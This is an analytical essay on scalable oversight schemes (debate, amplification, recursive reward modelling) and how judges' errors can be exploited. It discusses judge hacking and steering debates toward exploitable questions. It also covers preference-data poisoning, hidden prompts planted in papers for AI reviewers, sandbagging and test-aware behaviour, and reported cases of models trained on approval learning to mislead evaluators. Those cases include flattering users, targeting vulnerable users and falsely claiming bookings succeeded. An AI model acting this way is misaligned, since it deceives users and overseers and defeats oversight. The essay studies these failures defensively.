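# Human judges as the attack surface of AI oversight schemes

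## What do debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling ask of human judges?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people could not do themselves and cannot reliably check. Developers already steer AI systems by having people rate their output and training the systems to produce more of what people rated highly. This works for as long as people can tell good work from bad. In 2018 researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three schemes to make it work for longer: debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Each uses AI systems to reduce a hard judgment to one that a person can manage. A person whose verdicts such a scheme uses is a judge, and a language model in the same role is an AI judge. Each scheme depends on these easier judgments being correct and on nobody being able to cause errors in them.

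In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or say whether a car is driving well. Setting economic policy or running the security of a large computer network is "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do the job or take in enough of it to grade it. Training on real outcomes is possible in principle, but for economic policy it would be very slow because the data would take years to collect.

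Ordinary raters struggle with tasks much simpler than judging economic policy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 crowd workers check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with access to the web. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote and 87.7% for an AI rater built for the task. The reference labels came from more careful human raters, so people could still do this job.

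### How ratings become a training signal

The standard way to train on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then pay annotators to compare the model's answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to the comparisons. Finally, they have the language model produce many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

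The reward model gives every answer a score r. In the usual version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A's score is two points higher. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

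That formula has no term for truth. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer is often only the better of those offered, and sometimes all of them are wrong. If annotators cannot tell true from false in some field, the procedure rewards whatever sounds true to them.

RLHF has become one part of a longer training process. Developers can reward correct results directly where a program can check them, as in much of mathematics and coding. They also use AI systems to supply many of the comparisons, and outsiders do not know what share still comes from humans in the latest models. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so human judgment remains part of training. Its role is now to assess answers that no program can check, which is the kind of judgment the three schemes are meant to support.

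### Debate: one verdict at the end

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Both systems receive a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained to win as often as it can.

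"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after Bob's first statement and sure of the opposite after Alice's reply, each time because the judge lacked a fact that the other side had not yet mentioned. The debate therefore ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up, rather than when the judge feels confident.

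A second example shows how little the judge may have to check. There are 172 prime numbers below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She must also say how many lie below 512, which fixes her count for the upper half, and at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that range in half, Bob points again, and after ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime. If Alice had claimed 172, she could have given correct counts at every step, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

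Debate is attractive because the judge has to check so little, but this also makes it vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. In the prime-number example, the judge looks at only one of the 1,024 numbers, so the liar wins if the judge gets the last disputed claim wrong. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds for human judges is an empirical question.

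Because human judges' time is expensive, Irving and colleagues would train a model to predict their verdicts and use it to decide most debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate. A judge's verdict therefore serves mainly as a training signal, much as an annotator's does in RLHF. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate this way, to label answers for reward, on the grounds that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation.

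### Consultancy: the same judge without the opponent

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a comparison case without an opponent, to find out what the opponent adds to debate. A single consultant argues for one of two answers, and the judge asks questions until ready to decide. A coin toss decides whether the consultant must defend the right answer or the wrong one.

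In their experiments, the question was about a long science-fiction story that the consultant had read and the judge had not. The consultant could support an argument with short verbatim quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge had to take everything else on trust or work it out. The consultant's turns could be twice as long as a debater's, so that the judge got as much argument per round from one consultant as from two debaters.

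Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a non-expert judges the claims of a single expert whose word they cannot rely on. But a consultant is assigned the wrong side, and so has to be dishonest, in half of all cases, whereas a model trained by RLHF may be right much more often and may mislead only as a by-product of its training.

Most chatbot users are in much the same position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. There is no opposing debater with a reason to point out what the answer leaves out.

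### Amplification: a person at every small question

In amplification, a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into smaller questions, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to give that combined answer directly. With slightly better copies, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. At the start the model replies at random, so the person does all the work, but later the person mostly coordinates the copies.

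OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person might split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Each part is split again until it reaches a task that anyone with some training can do, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

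Amplification therefore depends on people at every step. They choose the smaller questions, answer the smallest, and combine the answers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes the limit of the process as a massive tree of humans consulting one another. If each person splits a question in three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, there are 59,049 questions at the bottom level. Whether the tree gives safe advice depends on who is in it and how they behave, and Hubinger considers it a valid concern that they might carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

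Christiano and colleagues avoid hiring 59,049 people per question by training a "human predictor", a model that imitates how the person splits questions and combines replies, and using it to generate most of the training data. The predictor needs relatively few examples because splitting a problem is easier to learn than solving it. On their toy problems, the method needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while learning the solutions directly took tens of millions of examples. But a predictor that imitates people well will also imitate their mistakes, and repeat them wherever the same sort of question comes up.

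The toy problems included finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-written program stood in for the person. The experiments show that the training loop runs, but they give no evidence about whether people can break down real questions, let alone how easily a bad answer to a subquestion would mislead them.

Debate and amplification both work on a tree of considerations. Amplification works through the whole tree, while a debate follows one branch to its end, on the assumption that two strong opponents will pick the branch that matters. A debate judge makes few decisions, each with a large effect on the outcome. The people in an amplification tree make very many, and a false reply near the bottom can pass upwards through people who didn't help produce it and see only a tidy summary.

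### Recursive reward modelling: a person with a helper

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) keeps the RLHF loop and adds help for the evaluator. A person trains a first agent, A₁, with ordinary feedback on a task they can evaluate without help. A₁ then helps them evaluate a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them evaluate A₃, and so on.

One example of recursive reward modelling is training an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training signal would take far too long. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and report on the flow of the prose. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could evaluate them, so the helpers can also learn from human feedback. The person reads the helpers' reports, looks at as much of the novel as seems necessary,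 and gives a rating.

Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. A bare yes or no, for example, can be as hard to check as to work out, so they suggest asking for an explanation along with the answer. But the explanation can also be convincing and wrong.

The human does a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain of agents grows. When A₅ is trained, the person rates work they know largely through A₄'s account of it. If no helper reports on some aspect of that work, the new agent may develop that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether the training can dampen them.

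The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is a single link of such a chain, and it suggests that the form of the help matters a lot. When raters saw the AI assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Search results and quoted evidence alone improved their accuracy on cases where the assistant was unsure, without reducing it when the assistant was wrong. Letting the AI rater decide the cases it was confident about, and people with evidence decide the rest, gave 91.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI rater alone. The gain did not last, because as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

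### Where an attack can come from

In computer security, a system's attack surface is all the points where an adversary can feed it inputs that make it go wrong. For an oversight scheme, that includes whatever its judges read. In debate, they read the debaters' statements and the passages the debaters choose to reveal. In amplification, they read every reply passed up the tree and all the source material at the bottom. In recursive reward modelling, they read the work and the helpers' reports on it. A crafted input is a message chosen, by intent or by optimisation, because it makes a judge err.

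Optimisation alone can produce crafted inputs. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result in which an agent trained on Atari games against a fixed reward model. Its score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. The agent needed no plan to deceive, because training reinforced whatever behaviour the reward model overvalued.

Language models drift in the same way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on models trained to satisfy an AI judge. Without an opponent to answer it, the model began to use impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". A person would probably find that remark ridiculous, so this trick may not work on human judges. But training against people would very likely produce tricks that do, because it rewards whatever works on them. Winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead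 of being right is called judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), models would likely do this to humans by exploiting their prior beliefs, intuitions and biases.

A model might also deceive deliberately. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes strategic deception from ordinary error by what it requires: some awareness of the situation, a goal, and a grasp of what others believe. It lists documented cases in existing models, including models that deliberately underperform on capability tests and models that behave better when they recognise a test. It is not known how common such behaviour will become as models improve. A judge's spot checks can expose a habit the model picked up in training, but a model that can tell when it is being checked may pass them all.

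The line between the two is not sharp. The same survey describes models that, after training on user feedback, learned to identify vulnerable users and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Ordinary optimisation produced this behaviour, but it is selective enough to look like a strategy.

The attacker may have nothing to do with the AI system. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes research papers containing instructions that human readers could not see, meant to sway any language model that helped with the review. These instructions don't affect a judge who reads the paper unaided, but they can mislead one who reads a helper's summary, as judges do in recursive reward modelling. Debate has a similar problem. Debaters can settle a dispute by revealing part of a web page, but Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the revealed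 material cannot itself be a lie. An outsider who can edit the page can break that condition without any contact with the judge.

Annotators can also attack the scheme themselves by submitting false judgments. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, cites work in which corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model, and other work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 300 labels, which one annotator could easily submit.

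Carelessness is probably far more common than sabotage. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers rely on language models for writing tasks, and a survey in which 34% of participants on one recruitment platform admitted to using them for open-ended questions. These figures may not apply to annotators who choose between two answers instead of writing one. But if an annotator pastes both answers into a chatbot, the developers unknowingly get an AI's judgement instead of a human's.

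### The judge as a black box

A compact notation makes it easier to say what a scheme needs from its judges. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the people in a scheme as a function H that takes a question and returns a distribution over answers:

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over Y. H represents the human judges. It takes a question from X and returns a distribution in ΔY, because people vary. If x is "Is this log line suspicious?", then H(x) might be 90% yes and 10% no. The scheme is a procedure M that can query H and use the replies, but has no access to how H produced them. M(H) is the procedure run with those judges.

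In the debate about primes, M handles the halving and puts one question about primality to H at the end. In amplification, M is the whole tree, with H at the bottom and at each point where branches meet. M can average out random errors by asking the same question many times, but this doesn't correct systematic errors, where most people get the same question wrong in the same way.

Irving and colleagues had used a simpler H, an efficient algorithm that always returns true or false. With it they proved that debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who merely checks a proposed answer can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Most computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE. Irving and colleagues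 offer the result as an analogy. Their theorem lets the theorist choose the judge to suit the problem, which nobody can do when the judges are people.

A person alone with a chatbot has to both decide what to check and carry out the check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore uses one error rate for how often a false claim passes a check and another for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

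In this notation, a crafted input is a question x for which H(x) puts most of its weight on a wrong answer. To use it, an attacker must also get M to ask x. This is often easy in debate, because the debaters' moves determine which question reaches the judge. UK AISI warns that trained debaters might steer M towards strange questions that people rarely encounter. Judges who are nearly always right about ordinary questions could be wrong about most of these. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough to establish that M(H) is safe, which a safety proof would need.

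## Why is a mistake that judges share more dangerous than a random one?

Adding judges makes it easier to outvote a random mistake, but it doesn't help with a mistake they all make. Paul Christiano, who helped devise both debate and amplification, imagines that one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to do harm. A team of many copies of him is fairly safe, because two copies will almost never feel the urge on the same day, and the rest can stop the one who does. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the team's work, it would persuade every copy that read it. Christiano treats the urge as a reliability problem and calls the argument an attack.

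### What a vote can correct

Suppose each of eleven judges is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least six of them err together:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

Here k is the number of judges who err, and C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick them. The sum is about 0.03%, so the majority is wrong in about one verdict in 3,400. But on an input that fools all eleven judges, the majority is always wrong, and a thousand judges fooled the same way would do no better. Voting can even raise the error rate. If each judge has a 60% chance of getting a misleading question wrong, a majority of eleven gets it wrong 75% of the time.

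Most real panels probably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose 1% of inputs fool every judge, and the judges err independently on the rest, with each judge's overall error rate still at 10%. Tests of individual judges would give the same result as before, but the majority is now wrong 1.02% of the time, about 34 times as often. The correlation between two judges' errors is only 0.09, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so a small study could easily miss it.

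Agreement is also a poor sign of safety on this panel. Its unanimous verdicts are wrong 2.8% of the time and its split verdicts only 0.03% of the time, because fooled judges always vote together and most splits come from independent judges disagreeing. Dewan reaches a similar conclusion about courts under political pressure in *When Consensus Acquits*. When someone can force the judges to agree, "consensus becomes the signature of capture", and the best defence is a rule against convicting by consensus. In AI oversight, that rule would discard many correct verdicts, because many questions are easy and honest judges agree on them.

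When crowd workers checked Gemini's sentences for Jain and colleagues, a majority vote raised their accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. If their errors had been independent, a vote among even three workers would have raised it by 9.4 points. So the workers probably made many of the same mistakes, though errors in the reference labels could explain some of the overlap.

This is what one would expect if people make mistakes for the same reasons. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement, limited attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise among the main weaknesses of human supervision. Hiring more people doesn't remove these weaknesses if the new people share them. UK AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. They have to go by how the code looks, and if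 they all look for the same signs of quality, the same bad code will fool them all.

A more robust voting rule doesn't solve this either. In ordinary polling, a single corrupted judge can distort the result without limit. *RoPoLL* describes a way of combining the scores of several AI judges that still works when up to half of them are adversarial. But an input that fools every judge in effect corrupts the whole panel, which is more than the method can withstand.

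### Making a group more reliable than its members

Random errors still matter, because amplification combines many decisions. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a result depends on ten of the model's decisions, and one bad decision spoils it, the result is bad 9.6% of the time. With a hundred decisions, it is bad 63% of the time.

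Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, building a group that fails less often than its members do. In his basic version, three agents discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and they vote for the proposals they approve of. Suppose each agent is bad 1% of the time and two good agents always outvote a bad one. The group then fails only when at least two agents are bad, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Combining ten of these decisions gives a failure rate of 0.3%, still below the 1% of a single agent, so the process can repeat without errors accumulating.

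This works only if the agents start out fairly reliable. If each fails 10% of the time, the vote reduces the failure rate to 2.8%, but combining ten decisions raises it to 25%, and every further round raises it again.

Good agents must also be able to recognise good proposals. Christiano imagines a question with 99 acceptable answers and one harmful one. If the agents cannot tell the harmful answer from the others, they have no basis for agreement, and it still comes up 1% of the time. Their abilities must also be roughly equal, because an agent much more capable than the other two could persuade them or sway the choice between their proposals. Plans with many steps are harder still, because if the group adopts one member's plan at the first step and the others don't fully understand it, they depend on that member for the rest.

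Voting among copies depends most on the assumption that the chance of failure is small on every input. On an input where nearly every copy fails, voting makes failure more certain. Christiano therefore treats attacks as a separate problem, security amplification, where the goal is to make a group harder to subvert than any of its members.

### How search finds a rare mistake

A systematic error that affects one output in 10,000 may seem too rare to matter. A developer who tests the judge on 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of never seeing it. But suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest. The chance that the batch contains at least one output that triggers the error is

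1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If an error makes the judge rate a bad output above all the good ones, a search for the highest-rated output will select the bad one whenever it appears. A judge who makes this error on 0.01% of outputs would approve a bad winner 63% of the time in a search over 10,000 outputs, and 95% of the time over 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. If the model wrote only 100 different outputs and repeated each one 100 times, the chance would be 1%. The error must also be large to do harm. If it only makes a terrible answer look mediocre, that answer still won't win.

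Searching for the top-rated output also picks up random errors, since an output may rank first because a judge was careless. But a second judge, or the same judge the next day, will probably mark it down. If the error is systematic, a second reading repeats it. Training makes this worse by reinforcing the winning outputs, so the next batch is likely to contain more outputs that exploit the same error.

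Experiments with AI judges suggest that exploitable errors can be much more common than one in 10,000. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that choosing the best of only ten outputs led to judge hacking in some cases. At a rate of one in 10,000, a batch of ten would contain an exploitable output only 0.1% of the time. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tested an AI judge that did not learn during the experiment. As the agent became more capable, the judge's accuracy fell in consultancy but held steady in debate. Neither experiment measured the rate for human judges, who may have fewer such errors or different ones.

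### How a debater can choose the final question

In debate, a dishonest debater may be able to choose a question that the judge gets wrong. In the primes example, Alice's total is one too high, so she has to count a number that isn't prime, but she can choose which one. The true counts for the lower and upper halves are 97 and 75. If she claims 98 and 75, Bob can object only to the 98. By choosing which half gets the false count at every split, Alice can lead the debate to almost any number. She might choose 91, which looks prime to many people but is 7 × 13. If the judge accepts 91 as prime, Alice wins even though Bob has made no mistake.

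Suppose that 0.1% of all possible final questions are exploitable in this way. A debate that follows a random path ends at one of them 0.1% of the time. If the dishonest debater can steer towards any of 500 independent final questions, the chance that at least one of them is exploitable is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

With 5,000 questions to choose from, it is over 99%.

The 39% is the chance that an exploitable question exists, and the debater still has to find it and steer the debate to it. A debater who can recognise only one exploitable question in ten has a usable one in about 5% of debates. An opponent who can block some of the paths lowers the figure further. In the primes example, Bob cannot block any, because an honest debater has to follow the lie wherever it goes.

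The chance of an opening also falls if the judge's errors are correlated across questions. Suppose the 500 questions fall into ten groups of 50, and the judge gets either all or none of a group wrong. The chance then drops from 39% to about 1%. But any opening would cover at least 50 questions, so rewording the question or moving to a neighbouring one may not help the judge. Debaters in training also take part in many debates. Once they learn what sort of question fools the judge, they can try to steer each new debate towards it, and the exploitable share of the questions they can reach will no longer be 0.1%.

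*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which sets out UK AISI's model of the judge as a function H, draws the practical conclusion that where H makes systematic errors, the procedure M has to ask different questions. A natural safety assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. How much this assumption guarantees depends on whether μ describes the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters put to them. In the example above, ε would be 0.1% for randomly selected questions, but it could be close to 39% for the final questions of debates steered by a skilled liar.

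Developers can test judges on the questions that trained debaters produce instead of ordinary ones. But to score the test, they would need to know the right answers, which are hard to get for the questions where they most need the scheme.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examine judge hacking theoretically in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols: A call for solutions* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* credits them with showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that robustness has to hold for every claim an adversary can reach, not just on average. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk, but predict that a majority vote will preserve any bias the jurors share.

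*Humans Correct Their Judgments* describes a small test of that prediction with AI judges. The experimenters gave the judges true or false beliefs about a topic and varied which belief was in the majority. Panels of three copies of one model voted correctly 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test shows that extra copies of a judge add little when most of them start with the same false belief, but it didn't measure how often people on a jury would share one.

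### When the evidence shares a mistake

Judges can also go wrong by counting the same mistake several times. Suppose ten experiments all indicate that an AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same flawed measurement, it could be as high as 10%. A judge who reads ten favourable reports may not be able to tell which case applies.

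*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared mistakes could lead developers to release a dangerous system by accident. If AI agents do much of the research on whether a system is safe, their work will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, because human judgement of such research is systematically flawed. Even correct results could lead to an overconfident conclusion if someone combines them wrongly. All of this could happen without any agent intending it. A post of the same title warns that debate and recursive reward modelling may not help, because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

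The problem also affects prover–estimator debate, a recent version of debate in which one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The guarantee that an honest debater can succeed requires a stable breakdown of the claim. The designers get that stability by taking majority votes over several pieces of evidence for each part, which they assume are independent. They acknowledge that questioning the judges cannot verify this assumption. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, by a writer who does not work on debate protocols, examines this weakness.

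## What happens when a model is trained to win human approval, and can AI helpers prevent it?

Training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by having people judge a model's output before and after ordinary RLHF. Unlike most earlier researchers, they did not deliberately prompt or train the model to deceive.

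The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that task, an average of 34 tests. Evaluators then judged whether the output was correct. For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programs, they hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

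Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One was fit to ratings from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other was fit to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The researchers had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had typically tried two or three simple tests.

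| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For the Chatbot Arena version, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a difference of −1.8 points. Guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only outputs where both versions of the model were wrong, so the trained model's mistakes were harder to spot, rather than simply being on different questions.

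The evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The result also didn't depend on a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after training. One would expect this if training had found errors that most people share.

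When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task, and its remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. So the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which alerted evaluators that something was wrong. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

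The programming result partly follows from the experiment's design, because the researchers modelled the reward on the evaluators' habits. Still, the reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as humans agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. The question-answering results don't have this problem. A bigger limitation is that both models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect grows or shrinks in larger models.

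Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The same sort of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. This may be because a model that learns to mislead people without being deliberately trained to do so has no internal sign of deceit for a probe to find.

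### Why agreement wins ratings

The best-studied way for a model to win approval is to agree with people. Researchers call this sycophancy, which covers any unwanted attempt to win human approval, including flattery and going along with a user's mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those assistants are long obsolete, but the researchers also examined why human ratings might encourage sycophancy.

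Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared, and had GPT-4 note how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a model of the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on which answer shows feature i more, αᵢ is that feature's weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

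Training can magnify even a six-point preference. Standard RLHF includes a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the model's original behaviour. If two answers differ in reward by δ, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(δ/β). Suppose annotators choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, δ is then about 0.24. With β at 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold, so a model that originally gave both answers equally often would give the agreeable one 92% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which a bias in the preference data tilts the reward and the tilted reward shifts the model's behaviour.

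The evidence from actual training is more mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms of sycophancy decreased.

People may prefer agreement because they like it, or because they can't tell that it is wrong. A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues isolates the second cause. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two replies to each, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. Crowd workers chose between the replies without access to the web. They were judging replies to someone else, so the agreement didn't flatter them. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.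 This part of the problem comes from ignorance, so raters who know the subject would presumably do better.

Claude 2's reward model had similar trouble. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply higher than a well-explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply higher than an unexplained correction 95% of the time. The agreeable replies were unusually strong, since each was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. They may resemble what a more capable sycophantic model would write.

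Research from 2026 attributes less of the sycophancy to the ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used a direction in models' internal activations that tracks sycophancy to compare preference data with the example answers that models learn to imitate before RLHF. The preference data scored as more sycophantic only for OLMo 3.

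I would expect both findings to survive alongside the older one.

Annotators' preference for sycophantic answers can be weak on average and still matter once amplified, and it can be strong on the questions they know least about. But correcting the ratings alone probably won't remove sycophancy if models also learn it from the examples they imitate.

### When the users are the judges

Developers can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small Llama 3 model and users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model told them about the error. Within a few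 rounds of training, the model was reporting bookings that had never happened. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful plans that users wanted it to endorse.

The targeting of vulnerable users mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. It appeared even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, because the conversations contained clues about which users those were. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change in that case, since those tests don't contain the clues that trigger the behaviour.

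Paid annotators are safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Those tricks exploit systematic errors, which a majority vote can't correct. The protection also weakens if annotators chat with the model themselves, because they then reveal something about who they are.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training set, making up as much as 75% of it, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. They also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking task. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, which the AI judge was less likely to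 detect.

The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real users would reward such behaviour. A real case followed within months, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

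OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the case doesn't prove that user feedback alone was responsible.

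Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly, and OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update. Like the new reward, the user trial largely measured whether people liked the answers at the time, so it was very unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when the user trials look good.

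### Annotators who do not do the judging

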